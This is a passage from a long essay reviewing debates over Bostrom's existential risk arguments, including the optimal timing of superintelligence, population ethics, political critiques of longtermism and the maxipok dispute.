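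which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The working paper says it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would lengthen our lives, but the forum version says only that this is "plausible". The weaker word is better, since the result depends on an assumption that people will live 35 times as long.

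Waiting may make the launch safer, so Bostrom next works out the best delay. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if this is negative. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year. The best delay is about eight months, when the risk is still almost 19 per cent. After that, ordinary deaths during the wait would cost more than the extra safety was worth. The table shows other cases.

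| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31, but a forum commenter noticed that the formula gives 31.4.) Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk isn't falling, waiting achieves nothing, and in the model the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 95 per cent risk.

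Bostrom describes the general pattern as robust, but some cases are very sensitive to the assumptions. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. With a 3 per cent discount rate on future years of life, it rises to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls back to zero. If people also care less about extra years the more they already expect to have, it becomes 4.4 years.

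The most elaborate version assumes that safety research will speed up once artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers can study the real system. In one scenario the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best policy is to wait 1.3 years after the system is ready. If the system would otherwise be five years away, it is better to build it sooner and then pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of progress and on somebody being able to pause, though he says the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

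People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work into secret military programmes, and says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

An earlier model also pointed in this direction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even larger risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore fail to reduce existential risk, since it could tempt such people to deploy AGI.

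### Objections to the timing model

People die too soon in the model. Its constant death rate, which leaves people an average of 40 years to live, implies that 2.5 per cent of them, or about 200 million, die every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than a third of that, because most people are still fairly young. With the true rate, the formula's best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat lower, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but it is still a matter of years.

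A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reached a similar delay by assuming a little concern for future generations. In the same example, launching after eight months gives present people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, leaving about 1,000 years, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen from 19 to 6 per cent.

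The same commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. He added that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable, although his own table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

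In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that the model ignores future generations, whom many people care about. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but only for people alive today, among whom the wish to protect grandchildren roughly balances the wish to save grandparents. Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also fears that policymakers will remember the argument for speed but forget its restrictions.

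Bostrom's best reply to the point about consent is that patients also need to know the odds before they agree to surgery, whoever has the final say. When a critic on the forum predicted that people would quote the paper to support acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

There may also be other ways to save present people. Critics mentioned ordinary research on ageing and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify waiting longer. He works out what would happen if death rates fell sharply before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. He thinks longevity research has been slow so far and that few people will choose cryonics.

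Some supporters of speed think the 2003 argument fails on its own terms. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post, the argument works for an asteroid that leaves the Earth lifeless but not for artificial intelligence. Machines that killed humanity might build a civilisation and settle the galaxy themselves, so the loss would be limited to the eight billion people now alive. The post supports delaying AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one. This is reasonable if only present lives are at stake. A decade's delay could result in about 620 million deaths (the post's figure is nearly a billion), while cutting the risk by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives in expectation.

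But Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a galaxy full of machines would count as a catastrophe if they had no experiences or cared about nothing worthwhile. The post replies that computers may be as capable of consciousness as brains, and that a delay is valuable only if it permanently changes the far future instead of postponing a takeover by machines. The second condition is fair, but research that gave the machines better values might meet it. The post also argues that aircraft and lifts became safe through use, but as Bostrom pointed out in 2002, trial and error works only when people survive the errors.

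### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Bostrom thanked for comments on the 2003 article, asked in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) why it should matter, from an impersonal point of view, whether this happens sooner or later. Some generation has to be the last, and its members will suffer from being last whenever they live.

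Although everyone dies, it matters whether a person dies at 30 or at 80, because someone who dies at 30 loses 50 years. People who never exist lose nothing, so this comparison doesn't answer Lenman. To answer him, one has to hold either that further generations are good in themselves or that they matter to those who came before. Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, also begins with the inevitability of extinction, compares several theories of population and concludes that we should take the risk seriously. Greaves adds that even a total utilitarian has some reason to want a smaller population if that makes extinction less likely, since more people could then live in total.

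Other philosophers deny that we have any duty to create happy people. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating new happy people. This fits the common judgement that a couple who decide not to have children wrong nobody.

Still, the absence of a duty doesn't prove that nothing of value would be lost. No one has a duty to write novels, but it would be a great loss if everybody stopped. Narveson's supporters can answer that living readers would miss the novels, whereas nobody would be left to miss the human race. But they do have to care about the victims of the catastrophe itself. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* points out that such a catastrophe could be among the worst things imaginable even if future people don't matter, because it would cut short the lives of everyone alive. Lewis's estimate shows roughly how much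 preventing that is worth. It supports a substantial safety budget, but not Bostrom's claim that a minute reduction in risk could outweigh a billion lives.

### The danger of a future full of suffering

A vast future could also contain vast suffering. Suppose it holds 99 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. That future is very good if the two count equally, but bad if suffering counts 100 times as much, in which case a larger future is worse. On the most extreme suffering-focused views, no amount of happiness can make up for one person's torture, so the enormous number of future lives Bostrom estimates is a reason to fear humanity's survival.

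This worry extends beyond a few pessimists. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that not everyone is sure extinction would be regrettable, and that Parfit returned to the subject at the end of the last book he published in his lifetime.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend efforts to prevent extinction, assuming that most of what is good or bad lies in the distant future. They have some reason for optimism, because hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, while many people want happiness, and later generations should have much more power to get what they want. Later generations might also relieve suffering that would continue without us, such as that of wild animals. But factory farming shows that people will cause suffering on a huge scale as a by-product of something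 else they want. Whether the future is good therefore depends largely on how its most powerful inhabitants treat those who can't defend themselves. Someone who thinks any serious suffering outweighs all happiness will not find this reply enough.

But a focus on suffering doesn't support rushing. One of Bostrom's forum critics said such views made a risky launch of superintelligence even less appealing. Another objected that the timing model treats death as the worst possible result, when a failed launch might leave people in servitude they could never escape. If every failure led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. If one failure in ten had that result and the rest killed everyone, the limit would be 88 per cent.

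### Reasons that don't depend on counting lives

Bostrom's non-utilitarian reasons from 2013 included loyalty to Robert Adams's shared human project and a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Both count against the gamble in his 2026 paper. A launch with a 50 per cent risk could raise the life expectancy of everyone alive and still be wrong. Similarly, it would be wrong for heirs to bet a farm that their family had worked for 300 years, even if they might gain on average, because the farm is not theirs alone to lose.

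Mogensen describes a related view, which he associates with G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, that humanity is itself a valuable thing we should conserve. People who love an old forest want that forest to survive, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone cut it down and planted a better one elsewhere. The view would explain why replacing humanity with equally happy machines could still be a terrible loss. But it gives no reason to fill the galaxy with people, since conserving something doesn't require making more of it.

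Samuel Scheffler, whom Mogensen also cites, argues that much of what we do, from cancer research to building institutions, would lose some of its point if we knew that humanity would die out soon after us. If so, extinction after our deaths can make our own lives go worse, and even a person-affecting view has to give the future some weight. People with much narrower concerns also have reason to worry about extinction. *Existential risk as common cause*, a forum post, gives the example of someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living, since extinction would leave nobody to enjoy it.

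These reasons are vague about how long humanity needs to last. We might fulfil a duty to our ancestors by handing on what they gave us, but the next generation would then have the same duty to us, so the obligation could continue for as long as there were people to inherit it.

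## Criticism of the politics and culture around the ideas

Some critics worry more about what powerful people might do with Bostrom's arguments than about whether the arguments are sound. They say, for instance, that the arguments could justify atrocities. They also object to the people who promote the ideas and the billionaires who pay for the research. An argument can be sound even if its supporters are self-interested, but funding can influence which questions researchers study and whose advice reaches governments.

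### Could astronomical stakes justify atrocities?

Émile Torres, who once wrote a book defending longtermism, is now one of its most vocal opponents. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting one in ten trillion of the 10²³ people who might one day fill the Virgo Supercluster. That fraction is ten billion people, so judged by the number of people helped, the second option is better by ten to one.

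Torres concludes that longtermists would sacrifice billions of living people for a tiny reduction in existential risk. This goes further than the published calculations, which compare two ways of doing good that don't involve killing anyone. The conclusion also requires the premise that it is right to do whatever has the best expected results, however terrible the means.

Someone in power could easily add that premise. Torres cites Olle Häggström, who feared what political leaders might do if they took Bostrom's argument seriously. If a president believed that bombing a city of ten million people would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, he could use Bostrom's smallest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives to justify the attack. It would save ten billion lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as it would kill, but it would almost certainly kill ten million people without preventing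 extinction.

Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and in 2013 he warned that politicians could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or repression. But Torres can point to Bostrom's defence of pre-emptive force and his later discussion of global surveillance.

Some later longtermists have a firmer answer. As Torres acknowledges, they accept side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do for the sake of the far future. Under such constraints, the president may not bomb the city, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five others. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, avoid them.

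Side constraints protect people less if they give way when enough lives are at stake. Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, points out that people who would never kill one person to save five may hesitate when it would save 100,000. Suppose someone sets the limit at a million lives. If expected future lives count towards it, the constraint would still allow that person to kill someone to reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. To rule this out, longtermists have to make the constraint absolute or refuse to count tiny chances of saving future people. Even an absolute constraint against killing would still allow people to neglect the poor, so it wouldn't settle Torres's first example.

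### Checking the disputed passages

Torres has repeatedly attacked Bostrom's description of past catastrophes as "mere ripples", and used the phrase in the title of a short book. The essay quotes the sentence fairly, including Bostrom's acknowledgement that such events are tragic for the people they strike. Bostrom's list includes both world wars, AIDS and Chernobyl. Torres adds the Holocaust, which Bostrom doesn't mention, though it was part of the Second World War. Bostrom was explaining why humanity has no practice in dealing with existential risks, and he had just written that calling a disaster endurable doesn't mean it is acceptable.

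The context makes the remark less callous but doesn't show that it is true. Bostrom claims that these catastrophes did not determine the long-term fate of the species. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, reply that nobody knows whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's course. Bostrom's own paper contains some evidence against him. He counts the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created, and the Allies built that bomb because of the Second World War.

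Torres also quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three, and four". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom's sentence begins by limiting the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres's omission is serious because Bostrom gave a different answer for people with person-affecting views in the same article.

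In another much-criticised passage of his dissertation, Beckstead wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, notes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that Beckstead later added that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable, and that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. As she says, this changes the practical advice without withdrawing the reasoning behind it. Anyone who values lives partly for their effects on the distant future has to explain why those effects shouldn't decide whom to save.

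The item on "dysgenic" pressures takes up four short paragraphs of Bostrom's 2002 paper. He suggests that an advanced society may need enough intellectually talented people, and worries that in some places intellectual achievement seems to go with having fewer children. He then gives reasons not to be alarmed, including that evolution is slow, that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, and that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence.

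Anyone who says Bostrom considered this a major threat has therefore misread him. But critics can fairly object that he treated an old fear of the eugenics movement as a reasonable hypothesis and offered genetic engineering as one reassurance.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email about Black people that he had written in the mid-1990s. Crary considers the apology itself racist. The email has no bearing on whether his arguments about extinction are sound.

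### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote "Democratising Risk". They call the field's original framework the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that there is value in using technology to become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp argue that it is dangerous to rely on these beliefs alone when making decisions that affect everyone, though they say that the beliefs' unpopularity doesn't make them false.

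Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that the beliefs are unusual. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered another survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men. This is indirect evidence at best, and Cremer and Kemp want much more research into what people around the world hope for in the distant future.

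Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a fair and sustainable future without much new technology in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that without technology we would have no chance of avoiding existential risks, but this is true only because he had defined the failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster. Someone who accepts this definition can never regard permanently stopping technological development as safe, however dangerous it is to continue.

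Cremer and Kemp also think the field gives up on bans too easily. The United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, but an international convention of 1976 seems to have curtailed research on hostile weather modification. This example is useful, though less so for technologies such as AI that companies badly want to build.

Cremer and Kemp also fear a "stomp reflex", in which frightened governments seize emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fear of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for how severe the disaster was. But governments may also use more of these powers when they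 are already coping badly.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp suggest separating research on how likely extinction is from debates about what makes a future good. They also want citizens' assemblies to consider proposed policies. They think citizens would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion people for a tiny increase in the chance of a distant utopia. That is probably right, but voters may give too little weight to people who haven't been born. Cremer and Kemp answer that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, for example about nuclear weapons.

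Any field attracts people who think its subject is important, so some imbalance is inevitable. The imbalance matters more when those people advise governments and depend on a few donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

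In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists. These accounts come only from the critics, but researchers who rely on a few donors may keep their criticisms to themselves even if nobody asks them to.

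### Present injustice and climate change

Crary doubts that better calculations would solve the problem. Longtermists compare outcomes by adding up wellbeing from a detached point of view, and she argues that nobody can recognise injustice this way. Floods might do equal damage to two villages, one because of a freak storm and the other because a company had drained the wetlands that protected it. The loss of wellbeing would be the same, but only the second village would have a claim against the company. Movements against racism and for Indigenous rights depend on this kind of history.

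According to Crary, longtermists consider only remedies that leave existing economic arrangements in place. On climate change, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements, but not the larger social changes she thinks are necessary. She argues that this suits rich donors, who can see themselves as saving the world without questioning the system that made them rich.

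Effective altruists reply that they can in principle assess campaigns for social change, but Crary thinks their method prevents it. Yet even a government that cares about justice has to compare benefits somehow when it chooses between flood defences and vaccines. Her criticism is more persuasive when applied to the causes of existential risk. States compete for weapons and companies for profits, so researchers who ignore politics and economics may misunderstand the dangers they want to prevent.

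The science writer Adam Becker makes a similar point in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Del Río Rodríguez, who is hostile to the book, Becker argues that nuclear war and climate change are fundamentally political problems that technology alone won't solve. *Book Review: “More Everything Forever”*, which is much more favourable, quotes Becker's criticism of OpenAI's Sam Altman for expecting a future superintelligence to deal with global warming, a plan Becker compares to asking for three wishes.

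Becker also says that Ord and MacAskill disagree with mainstream science on extreme climate change. A commenter on Del Río Rodríguez's post found that Becker's notes for this claim cite an article by Torres and a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book. Neither is a survey of climate scientists, so the claim needs better evidence.

Becker is less convincing when he writes that no lesser threat can outweigh an existential one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a climate disaster that humanity would survive but that would destroy a tenth of the future's expected value. The two risks are then equally serious, even for a longtermist. The same reasoning counts against anyone who dismisses climate change because it probably won't cause extinction. Torres criticises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the field, for saying that climate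 change won't be an existential risk without runaway warming. Tallinn may be right, but that doesn't settle how much the world should spend on preventing climate change.

The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 drew more attention to the movement's donors. MacAskill had advised FTX's charitable fund, which committed $14 million to his main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Crary calls the suspected fraud a sideshow, because she also objects to legal donations. Tax relief lets rich people direct money that voters would otherwise control. If someone who pays tax at 40 per cent gives away $1 million, the government may lose $400,000. But the same is true of gifts to opera houses and malaria charities, so this is an argument for reforming philanthropy in general.

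### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as reproducing social biases and spreading misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in which the journal Nature made this complaint.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

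Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be, though not every experiment included all of these questions. Reading about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

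| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Significance if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

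This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage, and most readers don't set research budgets or write regulations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

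*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. But it doubts that warnings about extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation.

### Did the warnings make the danger worse?

The philosopher Eric Schliesser takes the danger of extinction seriously and asks whether effective altruists have helped to increase it. He describes himself as a critic of longtermism but not of effective altruism as a whole. His blog post *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (29 November 2026) responds to an interview in which MacAskill welcomed the charitable money expected to follow the AI company Anthropic's stock market flotation. Schliesser wonders whether receiving this money is like winning a hand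 of whist on the Titanic.

He draws on the writer Michael Nielsen, who had just withdrawn his well-known online textbook on neural networks because he no longer wanted to help train people to build advanced AI. Nielsen imagines a world where all the technological problems of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to the hole in the ozone layer, appeared in 1901, and an equally difficult set appeared every year after that. Societies needed decades to develop institutions and agreements to deal with the real problems, so he thinks the imagined world would eventually have collapsed. If AI speeds up technology this much, making the systems obey their users won't be enough.

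Schliesser is slightly more hopeful, because societies did manage several of these dangers at once. He thinks it helped that a few imperial powers respected science and could tell other countries what to do. This is somewhat at odds with Cremer and Kemp's hope that more democratic decisions will make the world safer.

Cremer and Kemp had raised a related concern in 2021. They noted that Ord considered AI the largest existential risk but recommended research on building it safely instead of delaying or stopping it. Whether such advice made the danger worse depends on what would have happened without it. Other companies might have built similar systems slightly later and paid less attention to safety.

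Schliesser's charge also assumes that the danger is real, so if he is right, longtermists were worried about the right thing but may have helped to bring it about. Becker, by contrast, treats superintelligence as a fantasy, which would mean that longtermists have wasted money and attention on it.

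## Is reducing existential risk enough? The dispute over maxipok

People who agree that the long-term future matters most still disagree about how to improve it. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, does not distinguish between futures that avoid such a catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives but its future is only 80 per cent as good as it could have been. Few people would call that an existential catastrophe, yet the loss of value equals the expected loss from a 20 per cent risk of extinction.

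### Beckstead's proposal and Bostrom's answer

Beckstead raised this problem in 2013, when he proposed an adjustment to the astronomical waste argument. He wrote that a good deed can have three kinds of benefits. Curing a child's blindness helps the child directly, and it may slightly speed up economic development when the child grows up and works. A few deeds also change the long-run course of history, which he called a trajectory change. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have later, so Edison mostly sped up development. The US Constitution could easily have been different, and it is hard to amend, so its drafters changed the trajectory.

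Beckstead counted preventing extinction as an extreme trajectory change. The forum post *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for improvements to the long-term future that don't come from preventing an existential catastrophe. It also requires these improvements to be "sticky", because one that fades within a century adds almost nothing to a future of millions of years.

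Bostrom had argued that safety matters more than speed. Beckstead found this plausible, but didn't think the argument showed that safety matters more than other trajectory changes. Extinction would be far worse than a bad constitution, but working to prevent it doesn't always do more good. If a political reform would make the whole future one millionth better, and the same effort would cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million, the reform would do ten times as much good.

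One reader objected that later generations, who will know far more than we do, can change anything they dislike, whereas nobody can undo extinction, and that the dynastic struggles of ancient Egypt make no difference to us now. Beckstead conceded that people with the right values would repair most flaws, but he suggested some that might last. A constitution could favour one class and require such a large majority to amend it that reformers never succeed. An early market could allocate the resources of space according to wealth, permanently leaving a smaller share for people who would have used them well.

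Beckstead leaned towards broad measures, such as better education, science and political institutions, because most lasting changes are hard to predict. That unpredictability also weakens his case, since a reform with unforeseeable distant effects might make the future worse.

Bostrom replied in an email that Beckstead published with the essay. He wrote that anyone can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it until it amounts to "do what is best" and has "achieved perfect sterility". He pointed out that getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He said the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that people need a more complicated calculation if futures vary continuously between the two.

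Bostrom gave two reasons for expecting a fairly sharp division. Extinction is close to all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. A commenter added that the first superintelligence might also divide outcomes sharply, because its makers would either give it good values or lose control of the future. But Bostrom also accepted that some things, such as how well the world coordinates, might both vary and affect the long-term outcome by degrees. Beckstead replied that unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilisations converge on something near the best, the astronomical waste argument alone isn't enough to justify putting existential risk first.

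### A safer world that is worse

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed the objection in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine that advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every point.

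To compare such effects, they divide an action's impact into two parts:

impact = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

Here *x* is the action, and *b* is a baseline in which the agent wastes the time or money. *P*<sub>x</sub> and *P*<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe in each case. *K*<sub>x</sub> and *K*<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future if humanity does avoid it, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth zero. The first part of the sum is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

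For the world government, *P*<sub>b</sub> is 0.99, *P*<sub>x</sub> is 1, *K*<sub>b</sub> is 1 and *K*<sub>x</sub> is 0.95. Its existential impact is 0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05. The expected value of the future therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The world government still counts as an improvement under maxipok, because only existential impact matters under that rule.

The example works because the danger is small and brief. If the terrorists posed a risk of more than 5 per cent, the world government's benefit would outweigh its harm. The same would be true if the risk were 1 per cent per century for six centuries, since the chance of surviving all six would be only about 94 per cent. A real government would not know the risk or the harm this precisely. But the example shows that lowering existential risk can make the expected future worse, which matters for proposals such as the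 global policing Bostrom discussed in 2019.

MacAskill and Assadi then define maxipok more precisely, as the claim that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action close to the best in overall impact is also close to the best in existential impact. "Close" might mean 90 per cent of the maximum for overall impact and 88 per cent for existential impact.

Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and we can either raise that chance to 81 per cent or make every surviving future 2 per cent better. The first option has an impact of 0.01 and the second 0.016. The second option is better even though it has no existential impact, so precise maxipok fails here. A defender of precise maxipok has to explain why important decisions never have this structure.

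### Are futures all or nothing?

The explanation MacAskill and Assadi consider most seriously is a thesis they call Dichotomy. Under this thesis, possible futures form two clusters, one with almost no value and one with some particular high value, and nothing we do can produce a future outside them. If we can also shift the odds between the clusters, and differences within each cluster are small, then nearly all the good we can do comes from making the low-value cluster less likely.

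#### Convergence on good values

Bostrom's remark about good civilisations approaching the best path suggests one defence of maxipok. Any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible might go on to achieve 90 per cent. The analogy is with a passing object, which either falls into a planet's gravity or escapes.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Without rivals, the dictator wouldn't face competition that pushed society towards any particular form. Even without a dictator, people might follow a mistaken ideology or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on better values.

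One economic argument for convergence assumes only a little goodwill. Suppose people's satisfaction is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral causes. Each extra pound of personal spending adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra pound of moral spending adds about the same amount. For example, with 100 ln(*x*) + 0.01*y*, people spend their first £10,000 on themselves and everything else on moral causes, so someone with £20,000 gives away half of it and someone with £1 billion gives away 99.999%. If future people are immensely rich, even weak moral preferences could lead them to spend most of the universe's resources on moral causes.

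But some selfish desires may never level off, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Other desires are limited for each person but not for society, because many people can compete endlessly to be the richest. And people who do spend their wealth on moral causes may be wrong about morality and might, for example, build endless temples to their favoured god.

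A commenter on the paper made a partial case for convergence. People who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, might come to agree as they share what they know. But sharing knowledge wouldn't bring agreement if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. And people who want to do what is right might still agree on something false.

#### A limit on value

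Dichotomy might also be true because a near-best future is easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people living in freedom and peace on a restored Earth. Hardly anyone would give this up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better still and a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction. A theory that puts an upper limit on total value can explain why. Suppose the value of a future is 100 × tanh(*W*), where tanh is a function that never exceeds 1 and *W* is total wellbeing in suitable units. A future with *W* = 2 is then worth about 96, and one with ten times as much wellbeing is worth just under 100.

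This supports Dichotomy only if the limit is low enough that most surviving civilisations come close to it, but high enough that humanity isn't close already. MacAskill and Assadi repeat the objection about ancient Egypt, and add that a limit may make little practical difference. If the universe already contains a vast population, anything we add is a small change, and a curve is nearly straight over small changes.

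The most serious difficulty is suffering, which doesn't seem to have a corresponding limit. Imagine a future in which a huge number of beings endure excruciating pain. A new technology would either bring civilisation to a painless end before this happens, or make the population in pain ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology makes sense only if the chance of the painless end exceeds 90 per cent. (The paper says below 10 per cent, apparently having swapped the two probabilities.)

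If the value of happiness has an upper limit but the badness of suffering has none, bad futures won't all cluster around one value, and making one of them less bad could be the best thing to do. Humanity's survival might even be bad in expectation. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, and filling them all with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the common-sense utopia is good. Anyone who gave that outcome even a tiny probability would have reason to favour extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

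One commenter thought it unlikely that vast numbers of beings would live miserable lives, because those who preferred death could choose it. That assumes their makers would let them, and today's farm animals have no such choice.

#### Uses of resources that dwarf the rest

Another possibility is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If only pleasure matters, it would be whatever physical system produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that didn't make valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with one that did. In their precise version of the claim, the other worthwhile uses are on average less than a thousandth as good as those close to the best.

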